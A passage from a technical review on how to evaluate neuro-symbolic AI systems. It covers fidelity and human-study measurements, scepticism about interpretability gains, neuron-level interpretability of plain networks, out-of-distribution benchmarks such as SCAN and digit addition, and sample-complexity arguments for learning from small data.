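Human studies of neuro-symbolic systems with a separate concept extractor and inference layer are hard to find, so the best available evidence concerns AI in general. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and when the AI alone outperformed the human. The analysis covers many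 kinds of AI system, so it does not show that derivations are unhelpful, but it is a good reason to measure whether people make better decisions with a derivation rather than assume they will.

### Four measurements

#### Fidelity under changed inputs

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the output responds to a change as the derivation implies. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 images for which the derivation gives a red light as the only reason to stop, and edits the light out of each image. The output should change to "go". The results might be:

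- In 80 cases, the output changes to "go".
- In 15 cases, the extractor still reports a red light and the car stops.
- In 5 cases, the extractor reports no reason to stop, but the car stops anyway.

Fidelity for the whole system is 80/100 = 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. For the step from concepts to output, it is 80/85 = 94%, excluding the 15 extractor errors because they don't test that step. The remaining five cases are the most serious for the readable-derivation argument, since something other than the displayed derivation must have determined the output. If a system is claimed to derive every output from its rules, even one such case needs an explanation.

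The evaluator should also change details that the derivation doesn't mention, such as the colour of a parked car. If the output stays the same in 95 of 100 such cases, fidelity for irrelevant changes is 95%. The two figures are more informative separately than as an average. A system that always outputs "stop" would score 0% on the first test and 100% on the second, and the average of 50% wouldn't show that it ignores its input.

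Edited images can look unnatural, and Alshami and colleagues avoid some measures based on them because the edits can distort the results. The evaluator can check for this by making an equally visible edit that should not affect the output, such as replacing the red light with a different red light. If the output often changes, the editing itself is probably the cause. The evaluator can instead change the concept values inside the system, which avoids the problem but tests only the inference layer.

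#### Concept quality

The evaluator can measure concept accuracy on a small annotated sample, as in the test for reasoning shortcuts. If the system passes soft scores to a learned layer, the evaluator should also compute the leakage score and compare the system with a hard version. Testing familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations, as in the bird experiment, shows whether the extractor recognises each concept or relies on which concepts usually occur together.

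#### Length of the derivation

The length of a derivation can be measured as the number of concepts and rule applications a reader has to check. MNIST addition needs two digits and one addition, while an optimal plan for the three-disc Tower of Hanoi has seven moves. The evaluator should report the median length and the lengths of the longest 5% of derivations, because the difficult cases that people most want to understand may well have the longest derivations. If the system displays a shortened derivation, the fidelity test should use that version, since people will read that one.

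#### Tests with people

A prediction test measures understanding more directly than asking participants whether an explanation seems clear. Participants study some of the system's decisions and then predict its output on new inputs. These should include inputs the system gets wrong, because predicting its mistakes requires knowing how it works. Someone who can drive can predict most of a driving system's correct decisions without understanding the system.

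In a fault-finding test, the evaluator plants an error and asks participants to find it. For example, the evaluator might change a driving rule so that the car stops only if there is both a pedestrian and a red light, or make the extractor confuse pedestrians with red lights. Derivations should help most with faulty rules, because readers can see the rules in them. The evaluator should also count false alarms, since a participant who reports a fault everywhere will find every real one.

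The participants should be intended users who did not help build the system. One group should see only the outputs, and another should see the outputs with their derivations. A third group could see the outputs with derivations taken from other inputs. If the third group trusts the system as much as the second, the derivations are giving users confidence without helping them understand the system.

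Small studies can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose 60% of people answer correctly without derivations and 75% with them. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 150 people per group if each answers one question.

### The case that the gains are small

Some researchers think neuro-symbolic systems have done little for interpretability so far. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) reviewed 191 studies and concluded that the results are "less evident than imagined". They rated 74 studies low on explainability, 110 medium-low, 3 medium, 1 medium-high and 3 high, so 96% are in the bottom two categories.

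Zhang and Sheng rated each design's interpretability by whether people can read the representation that connects its neural and symbolic parts and whether they can follow its decision process. The three systems with the highest rating use logical neural networks, in which each artificial neuron corresponds to an element of a logical formula. DeepProbLog is in the medium-low group. One system that reasons with explicit rules still received the lowest rating, partly because a neural network supplies its concepts.

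The criticism of the extractor is justified, because a readable rule doesn't make the network that supplies its inputs readable. But the ratings are a poor measure of how much the rules help. They don't compare each system with the same system without rules, and a system with an opaque extractor and a readable inference layer may be much easier to understand than a network that is opaque throughout. The ratings also come from Zhang and Sheng's reading of the designs, not from tests with users.

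Marra and colleagues in effect reply that if a system meets their two conditions for being interpretable by design, bounded reasoning and shared meanings, people can trace which symbols led to a prediction. Michel--Delétie and Sarker add that symbols suit explanations because people already use rules and decision trees to explain things. These points suggest that such systems can be interpretable, but they don't show how many existing systems meet the conditions. Hitzler and colleagues, who are broadly optimistic, call the state of the field "still exploratory" and say that good benchmarks for explanations do not yet exist.

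### Plain networks have become easier to read

Arguments for neuro-symbolic interpretability usually rely on the alternative being a black box, an assumption that work from October and November 2026 has weakened. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most individual neurons in modern networks. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate directions. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these directions had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

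For comparison, a 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models both contributed to the change. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak responses the audit includes.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron responds to, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to a given passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. This is strong evidence that the descriptions are informative, although random text is an easy comparison and a model rather than a person made the predictions.

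Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron's contribution is the same.

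These descriptions already have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

However, readable neurons do not make a derivation readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token, a word or part of a word, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even in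 the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the equivalent test kept 320 neurons in each layer for each token, which would take a person much longer to check than two digits and their sum.

Researchers also have not solved the larger problem of understanding whole networks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term focus on fully explaining how networks work to research that can help with safety sooner.

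A fair interpretability test should compare a neuro-symbolic system with a plain neural network plus the best available tools for interpreting it, and give participants equal time with both. The neuro-symbolic system probably still has an advantage on tasks with a few well-defined concepts and short derivations. That advantage is less certain if the system's concept extractor is a large network that nobody has examined.

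The same tools could make neuro-symbolic systems more interpretable by explaining the part that a derivation leaves out. If an engineer found that the neurons behind a "pedestrian" concept respond to red lights, they would have found a reasoning shortcut. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, but Cammarata also retrained an older image network, InceptionV1, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

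## Measuring out-of-distribution handling

People expect neuro-symbolic systems to cope with unfamiliar inputs because a rule with variables also covers cases that never occurred in training. For example, "*x* twice" means "do *x*, then do *x* again" for any action *x*. A system that has this rule only needs to learn what "jump" means to carry out "jump twice". It can also recombine parts it already knows, so it should be able to work out "jump left" from "walk left" and "jump right".

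Marra and colleagues want researchers to test how much this benefit depends on the encoded knowledge being true in the new setting. For example, a rule to stop at red lights will help a car in an unfamiliar city, but a rule to keep right will cause accidents in a country where people drive on the left.

### Four kinds of shift

Inputs can differ from the training data in several ways, and the argument is much stronger for some of them than for others.

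| Shift | Example in digit addition | What the argument predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations | A 3 and a 5 never occur together in training | Little or no loss, because the rule covers every pair |
| Longer or larger problems | Training uses 3-digit numbers, the test 20-digit ones | The rule still holds, but there are more digits to misread |
| Changed rules | The task changes from addition to multiplication | The system works once someone supplies the new rule, provided its concepts are right |
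| Changed appearance | The digits come from photographs of street signs | No direct help |

Rules help directly with new combinations, larger problems and changed rules because these shifts affect how the system uses its concepts. A change in appearance instead affects the concept extractor, which is an ordinary neural network.

The other predictions also depend on the extractor, which has to recognise each concept whatever else is in the picture. The models that inferred a bird's white belly from its species could not do this. A reasoning shortcut that is harmless under the old rules can also cause errors under new ones. A single score for "out-of-distribution accuracy" hides these differences, so an evaluator should test each shift separately.

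### How small errors build up

Suppose an answer is correct only if the system reads all *n* symbols correctly. If it reads each one correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then

P(correct answer) = *p*ⁿ

With 20 symbols, the results are:

- 99% accuracy per symbol: 82% correct answers
- 95% accuracy per symbol: 36% correct answers
- 90% accuracy per symbol: 12% correct answers

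For the system to get 90% of the answers right, the extractor would need about 99.5% accuracy per symbol. A modest change in the symbols' appearance can therefore cause many wrong answers, even when the system's rules are perfect. If unfamiliar handwriting lowers the accuracy per digit from 99% to 95%, the share of correct answers falls by more than half.

The formula fits real results well. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) uses it as a reference for sums of longer handwritten numbers. The system in the paper replaces the exact probability calculation with a trained approximation. Two numbers of *N* digits contain 2*N* images, so an extractor that reads 99% of images correctly should get 0.99²ᴺ of the sums right. The figures below are measured results for three versions of the system.

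| Digits per number | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 97.4–97.7% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 95.8–96.0% |
| 4 | 92.3% | 92.1–92.6% |
| 15 | 74.0% | 75.9–76.8% |

The researchers trained a separate system for each length, so none faced a shift in length. Accuracy still fell by about 21 percentage points. An evaluator who trained on short numbers, tested on long ones and saw the same drop might wrongly conclude that the system had failed to generalise.

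Errors are not always independent, however. Suppose one page in ten is so blurred that the system misreads every digit on it, while it reads all other pages perfectly. The accuracy per digit and the share of correct sums are then both 90%. Some tasks also don't require every symbol to be right. A car that faces both a pedestrian and a red light will stop even if it detects only one of them.

### New combinations: the SCAN benchmark

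SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, is a widely used test of new combinations. A system has to translate simple English commands into actions, so "jump twice and look left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN LOOK. The commands stay the same from test to test, but researchers divide them between training and test sets in different ways. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, used four of these splits:

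- **Simple:** a random division.
- **Jump:** the training set contains "jump" only as a command by itself, and the test set combines it with other words, as in "jump twice".
- **Around right:** the training set contains "around" and "right", but never the phrase "around right".
- **Length:** training commands require at most 22 actions, and test commands require 24 to 48.

The simple split is a poor test of whether a system has learned rules, even though every test command is new. According to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), networks can succeed at it because the test commands are similar to ones they have already processed. Recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, averaged 100% on a random split but only 12.5% when the test required a combination held out of training.

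Chen and colleagues compared their Neural-Symbolic Stack Machine (NeSS) with several neural networks. The table gives the percentage of test commands that each system translated correctly.

| System | Simple | Jump | Around right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recurrent network | 99.8 | 0.08 | – | 13.8 |
| Convolutional network | 100 | 69.2 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Recurrent network with a learned stack | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
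| Primitive Substitution | 99.9 | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 |
| Equivariant network | 100 | 99.1 | 92.0 | 15.9 |

The symbolic part of NeSS is a stack machine, a program that keeps partial results in a pile and works on those at the top. It has seven operations, such as reading the next word, writing actions and joining two sequences of actions. A neural network chooses each operation from only the next word, the top two levels of the stack and a memory of finished pieces, so its inputs at each step are similar for long and short commands.

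The last two systems in the table are neural networks with architectures designed for this kind of generalisation. They have no symbolic part but scored about 99% on the jump split, so that split is weak evidence that symbols are necessary. The length split is much stronger evidence, since no network in the table scored above about 20% on it. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) reports the same pattern for a different neuro-symbolic system, which also scored 100%.

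A stack machine is not enough by itself, however. NeSS also learns to group words that work in the same way, such as "twice" and "thrice". Without this component, two of five training runs still reached 100% on the length split, but three fell to around 20%. Chen and colleagues use the command "jump around right thrice" to explain the failures. "Jump around right" means doing a right turn and a jump four times, which makes eight actions, so the whole command requires 24. A system that wrongly combines "right thrice" first produces only 16. It can still score 100% in training, where the pattern does not occur.

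The same example shows that the length split mixes two shifts. With its limit of 22 actions, "jump around right twice", which takes 16, stays in the training set, but "jump around right thrice" goes in the test set. A system may therefore fail because the command takes more actions or because the combination is new, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### When the grammar matches the benchmark

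The network in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) also scored 100% on all four splits. It proposes a set of translation rules, called a grammar, and checks it against the training commands. Its developers trained it on many artificial grammars, and Chen and colleagues object that these were very similar to SCAN's. Each artificial grammar had four to nine rules that translate one word into one action and three to seven rules that combine the results, such as a rule that translates "*x* and *y*" as the actions for *x* followed by the actions for *y*.

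With this preparation, the system only had to find the right grammar within a narrow range that included grammars like SCAN's, but it still had to search through many candidates. When limited to its first proposal, it scored 0% on the length split and 13.3% on the simple split. According to Chen and colleagues, the restrictions on its grammars also made it unusable for two of their other benchmarks.

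In an extreme case, a programmer could write SCAN's grammar into a short program, which would score 100% on every split without any training. The score would confirm that the programmer knew the grammar, but it would be no evidence that the program could handle a language whose grammar nobody had supplied.

Developers can sometimes supply the rules themselves. A system that adds handwritten numbers needs the same rule of addition wherever people use it, so its test should focus on whether it can still read the digits. But if developers claim that a system *learns* rules that extend to new cases, someone outside the team should change the grammar after the system is finished. For instance, they could add a word that reverses the order of the actions and provide a few training examples. A system with a grammar tailored to SCAN may have no way to represent the new word.

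NeSS is less open to this objection because it doesn't assume a particular number or form of rules. Chen and colleagues trained the same design to translate English into French and tested it on new combinations with the invented word "daxy". All its translations had the correct meaning, compared with 12.5% for a standard recurrent network. But Primitive Substitution, which has no stack machine, also scored 100%, so this test doesn't show that the symbolic part was necessary. The operations of NeSS's stack machine also suit tasks whose output consists of translated pieces joined together.

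### Larger problems: Neural Logic Machines

*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao et al., 2019) tested whether a system can learn rules from small problems and apply them to larger ones. A Neural Logic Machine receives facts such as "A is B's father" and computes new facts in layers, each of which can imitate a step of logical deduction. It applies the same small network to every object or group of objects, so it needs no more weights when the number of objects grows. It learns the rules without being given any, and people can't read them because they remain in its weights.

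Dong and colleagues compared it with a memory network, a neural network that looks up stored facts. The memory network's figures for family trees and graphs are averages over all individual predictions.

| Task | Size in training | Size in test | Neural Logic Machine | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person have a father in the tree? | 20 people | 100 people | 100% | 59.8% |
| Are two points at most six steps apart? | 10 points | 50 points | 100% | 43.9% |
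| Sort a list of numbers | up to 12 | 50 | 100% | 90% |
| Find a path | up to 12 points | 50 points | 100% | 12% |
| Rearrange blocks to match a target | up to 12 blocks | 50 blocks | 100% | 0% |

The question about fathers gives the clearest comparison. The memory network answered it with 99.9% accuracy at the training size, so its failure with 100 people shows that it could not handle larger problems. In the blocks task, it already scored 0% with 10 blocks, so its 0% with 50 blocks does not show any effect of size.

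Problems can also grow in ways other than the number of objects. Dong and colleagues trained the path-finding system on routes of up to five steps and tested it on larger graphs, but only on routes of exactly four steps. The number of layers limits how many steps of deduction a Neural Logic Machine can make at once, so perfect scores with more objects don't imply that it could follow longer chains of reasoning.

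Training was unreliable for some tasks. Only four of ten runs on the blocks task passed the final training exam, which required a perfect score at the largest training size. For recognising a maternal great-uncle, only two of ten runs succeeded. An evaluator can legitimately discard failed runs because they can be identified without looking at the test results, but those runs still count towards the total training required.

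Most of these tests bypassed perception by giving the system correct facts. In one small extension, Dong and colleagues replaced some facts with images of handwritten digits, and the system had to decide whether a point was next to one marked 0. After training on graphs with 10 points, it was 99.4% accurate on graphs with 50. This is encouraging, but each answer depends only on a point's immediate neighbours, so errors have little chance to build up.

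Chen and colleagues tested a larger increase in size. They trained NeSS to analyse the structure of computer programs, using 100 to 150 examples with an average length of about 10 words or symbols. It then analysed programs of length 5,000 without errors, while three neural networks without a symbolic machine scored 0%. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that a neuro-symbolic design is necessary. But the same networks had already scored between 0% and 0.8% on new programs of length 10. The test is strong evidence that NeSS can handle programs much longer than its training examples, but it doesn't show that the networks failed because of the length.

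### Longer numbers

Digit addition tests longer problems and imperfect perception together. In an early test, Manhaeve and colleagues used the digit network that DeepProbLog had learned from single-digit sums to add two-digit numbers, without further training. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a system trained on two-digit sums. This supports the idea that correctly grounded concepts can be reused, though a person had to adapt the program to the new task.

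In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a much larger shift. Their system, NToC, has to learn the rules of addition as well as the digits. They trained it on 3-digit numbers and tested it on numbers with 5, 10 and 20 digits. They compared it with systems including DeepProbLog, which received the correct rules, and two neural networks with memory, a DNC and an LSTM. All the systems received 100 labelled digits for pretraining and processed the numbers one place at a time, starting with the ones.

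| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NToC | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| DeepProbLog | 89.7% | 80.9% | timed out |
| DNC | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% |

NToC's lead over the DNC grows from about 4 to 12 percentage points, which makes it look as if the DNC coped worse with length. But the formula for error build-up suggests another explanation. Two 5-digit numbers contain 10 images, so a score of 91.2% corresponds to an accuracy of 0.912^(1/10), or 99.1%, per image. Applying the same calculation to the other scores gives:

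- NToC: 99.1% at all three lengths
- DNC: 98.7%, 98.6% and 98.6%
- LSTM: 98.0%, 97.6% and 97.4%

The DNC was hardly less accurate per image on longer numbers. It made slightly more errors than NToC at each position, and longer numbers magnified the difference. Only the LSTM clearly got worse with length. Processing the numbers one place at a time may have helped the networks a great deal, because it gave them part of the structure that a symbolic rule would provide.

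Liu and colleagues repeated the test with digit images from the training set, which makes perception easier. NToC's score for 20-digit numbers rose from 68.6% to 91.9%, so most of its errors came from misread digits and not from faulty rules. The DNC reached only 73.3%. The remaining gap is better evidence for the value of NToC's learned rules, because it is less likely to be due to perception.

In the same study, the models were trained on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, shown as pictures of digits, and tested with seven or nine. NToC chose the right moves in 86% of sequences, compared with 79% for the LSTM and 67% for the DNC.

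Computing time can limit such tests before accuracy does. In the October comparison in *DPNL* (2026), DeepProbLog did not finish when the numbers had three or more digits, and an exact version of Scallop timed out at two. During training, the systems received only the total for whole numbers. An evaluator should count timeouts as failures or report them separately, because leaving them out would make a system look better at the lengths it can't handle.

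### What neural networks can do without built-in rules

Language models have weakened the argument that long SCAN commands require a symbolic component. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports 99.7% accuracy on any SCAN split, including length. The prompt contained a handful of examples that break a problem into simpler ones and solve them in order, and the model received no further training.

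*ALTA* (2024) nevertheless states that no Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had reliably solved the length split without a symbolic decomposition of the task or training data from a symbolic system. Both statements can be true if worked examples of how to divide a command count as a symbolic decomposition. People who know the benchmark's grammar can write much of it into such examples, so the objection to tailored grammars applies to prompts too. SCAN has also been public since 2018, so a language model may have seen its test commands during pretraining.

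*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reached a similar result through training. Lake and Baroni trained a Transformer on many small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so it had to infer them from a few examples each time. On SCAN splits that combine familiar words in new ways, its error rate was below 1%, but it failed the length split. The study is good evidence that a network can learn to recombine words without a symbolic component. However, the training tasks gave the network practice in the same kind of generalisation the test required.

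Puzzles with uncertain inputs have been harder for language models. I-RAVEN contains puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test. The solver must work out how shapes change across a three-by-three grid and choose the missing picture from eight options. I-RAVEN-X has longer rows and a wider range of values. It can also simulate perceptual uncertainty by adding irrelevant attributes and replacing exact values with probabilities, similar to those a concept extractor outputs.

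In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) gave text versions of these puzzles to two reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. They also tested a neuro-symbolic system called ARLC.

| System | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 86.6% | 17.0% |
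| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 23.2% |
| ARLC | 98.6% | 88.0% |

Guessing would give 12.5%, so o3-mini did little better than chance on the harder version. Later work by the same group found that reasoning models handled longer rows and wider ranges better than ordinary language models did, but still had great difficulty with uncertainty. This suggests that an inference layer can help indirectly when the appearance of the input changes. It can take several possible readings into account instead of relying on one, though it can't make the extractor itself more accurate.

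The comparison favours ARLC, which its developers designed to solve this kind of puzzle and to take probabilities as input. Both reasoning models date from early 2025 and much stronger models have since replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### A test procedure

The evaluator should first name a single shift and build a split in which the training and test sets differ only by that shift. To test new combinations in digit addition, for example, the evaluator could remove every pair of a 3 and a 5, in either order, from the training set and test only on those pairs. The training set must still contain many 3s and 5s in other pairs, or the system might fail because it never learned the digits.

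Several checks can show whether the split really contains the intended shift:

- **Search the training data for the held-out cases.** With a pretrained model, this includes the pretraining data if they are available. If they are not, the evaluator can write new test cases with invented words or rules.
- **Compare everything else.** The test set should match the training set in image quality, length and the frequency of each concept, except for the property that the evaluator meant to change.
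- **Train a copy of the baseline on cases like those in the test.** If this copy also does badly, the test cases are probably just harder, and the low score is not evidence of a failure to generalise.

The evaluator should then report accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs side by side, for both the system and its baseline. The size of the drop alone can be misleading. A system that falls from 98% to 90% loses more than one that falls from 60% to 58%, but is still far more accurate. If the shifted problems are longer, the report should also state how much accuracy would drop from accumulated errors alone.

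Running the ablations with no rules and with wrong rules on the shifted inputs shows whether the symbolic part is responsible for the result.

Finally, the evaluator can locate the failure by repeating the test with perfect concepts. Suppose a system adds 94% of 3-digit numbers correctly but only 50% of 20-digit numbers. If the extractor reads each digit with 99% accuracy, error build-up would explain a fall to 67% (0.99⁴⁰), but not to 50%. The evaluator then gives the inference layer the true digits. If it now adds 100% of the 20-digit numbers correctly, the rules are sound, and the extractor must be making more errors per digit on long numbers than on short ones. If it adds only 75% correctly, the rules fail on some long numbers, perhaps because the system learned to carry digits incorrectly. Together with the extractor's error build-up, that would explain the whole drop, since 0.67 × 0.75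 is about 0.50.

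## Measuring learning from small data

If a rule covers cases that never occurred in training, developers should also be able to leave out many training examples, because a correct rule excludes wrong answers that the data would otherwise have to exclude. For instance, a network given the rule of addition doesn't need examples to learn that 3 + 5 isn't 9.

"Small data" commonly means either few examples overall or examples that are very unevenly distributed, a distinction Hitzler and colleagues draw in their seminar report. Most published tests concern the first meaning. A hospital with 10,000 scans, only 12 of which show a rare disease, has small data in the second sense. An evaluator who cares about rare cases should report a score for each class, because a system that misses all 12 can still have high overall accuracy.

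### How correct rules reduce the number of examples

In learning theory, a hypothesis is one complete way of mapping inputs to outputs. Suppose a learner has a finite set of hypotheses, one of which is always right, and chooses any hypothesis that fits all its training examples. A standard result gives a number of examples that is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

- m is the number of training examples, which must be independent random draws from the same source as later inputs.
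- |H| is the number of hypotheses in the set.
- ε is the highest acceptable error rate on new inputs.
- δ is the highest acceptable probability that the learner ends up with a worse error rate than ε because its training examples were unrepresentative.

The proof starts with one hypothesis whose error rate is above ε. It fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

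With ε = δ = 0.05 and 2²⁰ (about a million) hypotheses, 338 examples are enough. If rules exclude all but 2¹⁰ (1,024) of the hypotheses, 199 examples are enough. The rules exclude 99.9% of the hypotheses but reduce the number of examples by only 41%, because the formula uses the logarithm of |H|. Each halving of the hypothesis set saves about 14 examples.

Rules can reduce the number of examples needed by much more if they determine most of the task. Suppose a network can already sort images of digits into ten groups but doesn't know which group is which digit. Without the rule of addition, it has to learn one of 19 sums for each of the 100 pairs of groups. There are 19¹⁰⁰ ways to assign those sums, and the formula gives 5,949 examples. With the rule, the network only has to match each group to a digit. There are 10¹⁰ ways to do that, and the formula gives 521 examples.

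### What the bound leaves out

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but a real system may need far fewer. The ratio of 5,949 to 521 therefore doesn't measure how much data the rule of addition saves in practice.

The formula also assumes that the correct hypothesis is in the set, and a wrong rule can exclude it. If the rules for MNIST addition capped sums at 17, the system would get every 9 + 9 wrong, which is 1% of pairs, however much data it received. The formula would not reveal the problem, since a smaller set always gives a smaller m. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints may make a system worse.

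For modern neural networks, the formula gives unrealistically large numbers. Xu and colleagues used a network with about 1.5 million weights in one of their semantic loss experiments. At 32 bits per weight, the formula gives roughly 680 million examples. Yet the same network, without any rule, reached 94% accuracy on MNIST after training on 1,000 labelled images.

The bound has to cover the worst hypothesis that fits the data, but gradient descent finds some kinds of solution much more easily than others. A rule therefore does not reduce the amount of data needed if it only excludes hypotheses that training would never have reached. The bound gives a reason why rules could help, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

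### Learning concepts from labels

Rules leave a neuro-symbolic system with less to learn, but many of these systems also learn less from each example. They have to learn their concepts from labels alone, and a label usually carries less information than annotated concepts. For example, if all digits are equally common, annotating two digits provides about 6.6 bits of information, while their sum provides about 4.0 bits and a yes-or-no label at most 1 bit.

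Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, worked out when labels are enough to learn the concepts. Their condition, which Marconato and colleagues call k-unambiguity, can be checked easily by considering examples in which all *k* inputs show the same concept. The rule is k-unambiguous if each concept then gives a different label. Addition meets this condition, but XOR doesn't, because two 0s and two 1s both give the label 0.

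If the rule passes, enough labelled examples will teach the network its concepts to any desired accuracy, provided that a single network processes each input separately and can learn the correct mapping from inputs to concepts. If the rule fails, the network may learn a reasoning shortcut that more data of the same kind cannot correct. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) also derives this limit for neuro-symbolic tasks in general.

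Even a k-unambiguous rule may require many examples, because some mistakes rarely affect the label. Labeling a pair of digits with their sum and labeling it with the larger digit are both k-unambiguous rules. Suppose a network reads every 0 as a 1 and all other digits correctly. Its sum is wrong whenever a pair contains a 0, which happens in 19% of pairs, but its larger digit is wrong only when both digits are 0, which happens in 1%. For a 95% chance of including at least one pair that exposes the mistake, the training set needs 15 pairs labeled with sums or 299 labeled with the larger digit.

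Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The number of examples that guarantees a concept error below ε grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε for sums, and with 1/εᵏ for k-unambiguous rules in general. With two images per example, reducing the acceptable concept error from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies that number by about 10 for sums, but by about 100 under their general guarantee.

### The Concept Learner on a tenth of CLEVR

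The best-known evidence for small-data learning comes from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of cubes, cylinders and spheres with questions about them. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) compares the Concept Learner, which turns each question into a short program, with MAC and TbD, two neural networks that learn to attend to relevant parts of an image. The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

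| System | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| MAC with object outlines | 98.7 | 68.4 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 54.2 |
| TbD with object outlines | 99.0 | 55.0 |

The systems are almost equally accurate when trained on all the data, but with a tenth of it, the Concept Learner is about 30 percentage points ahead of the best neural network. Its developers had programmed how to carry out each step, such as selecting the red objects or counting them, so it only had to learn the concepts and how to translate questions into programs.

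The Concept Learner had some extra help in this comparison. Its object detector had trained on another 4,000 CLEVR images with a box marked around every object. The system used 5,000 images, so the total was about 9,000, or 13% of the 70,000 in the full training set. The detector's object locations are probably not the main reason for the lead, because giving object outlines to MAC and TbD hardly improved them. The Concept Learner had also trained on ordinary photographs beforehand, but skipping that step lowered its accuracy by only half a point. Its developers also had to design the programming language and arrange the training in four stages, which they found essential.

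The lead was much smaller when the systems had to learn a single new concept. They first trained on images without purple objects, then on 100 images with them. The Concept Learner reached 93.9%, 6.1 points ahead of TbD and 4.6 ahead of IEP, another neural network. All the systems in this test used a question-interpreting component already trained on the full dataset, so they had less left to learn.

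Later publications describe the main result inconsistently or too broadly. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) reports a 14% lead on 10% of the data without explaining why this differs from the original table. Susskind, Arden and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI: An Emerging Class of AI Workloads and their Characterization*, use the CLEVR result to recommend neuro-symbolic models wherever training data are limited. This recommendation is too broad because CLEVR has only three shapes and a small vocabulary, and its questions are easy to express as programs. On real photographs, the Concept Learner was only about as accurate as its neural competitors.

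A neuro-symbolic system showed a similar advantage on arithmetic. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) reports that a neural baseline needed 25% of the training data to exceed 90% accuracy on an MNIST arithmetic task, while the neuro-symbolic system needed less. The study concludes that neuro-symbolic systems do best when they implement arithmetic or other known functions.

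The ratio is even larger for Sudoku. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with symbolic solvers, compares a system that needed 25 training examples with a neural network that needed 216,000. The neural network had to learn the rules of Sudoku, which the first system already had. *Position* acknowledges the objection that these are different learning problems, but argues that the purpose of the design is to make the problem easier.

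That is a reasonable reply for someone who knows the rules and wants a working system. But the ratio of 8,640 exaggerates the difference in learning. The 25-example result measures whether the outputs obey the Sudoku rules, which the solver enforces anyway, so it is weak evidence of how well the network learned to read digits. Each Sudoku grid also has 81 cells, so the 25 examples contain 2,025 cells.

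### Semantic loss with 100 labels

Xu and colleagues tested the semantic loss with a rule that contains very little knowledge, namely that each image belongs to exactly one class. The loss pushes the network to assign a single class even to images without labels. The table shows accuracy in percent on MNIST and on FASHION, a similar collection of clothing images.

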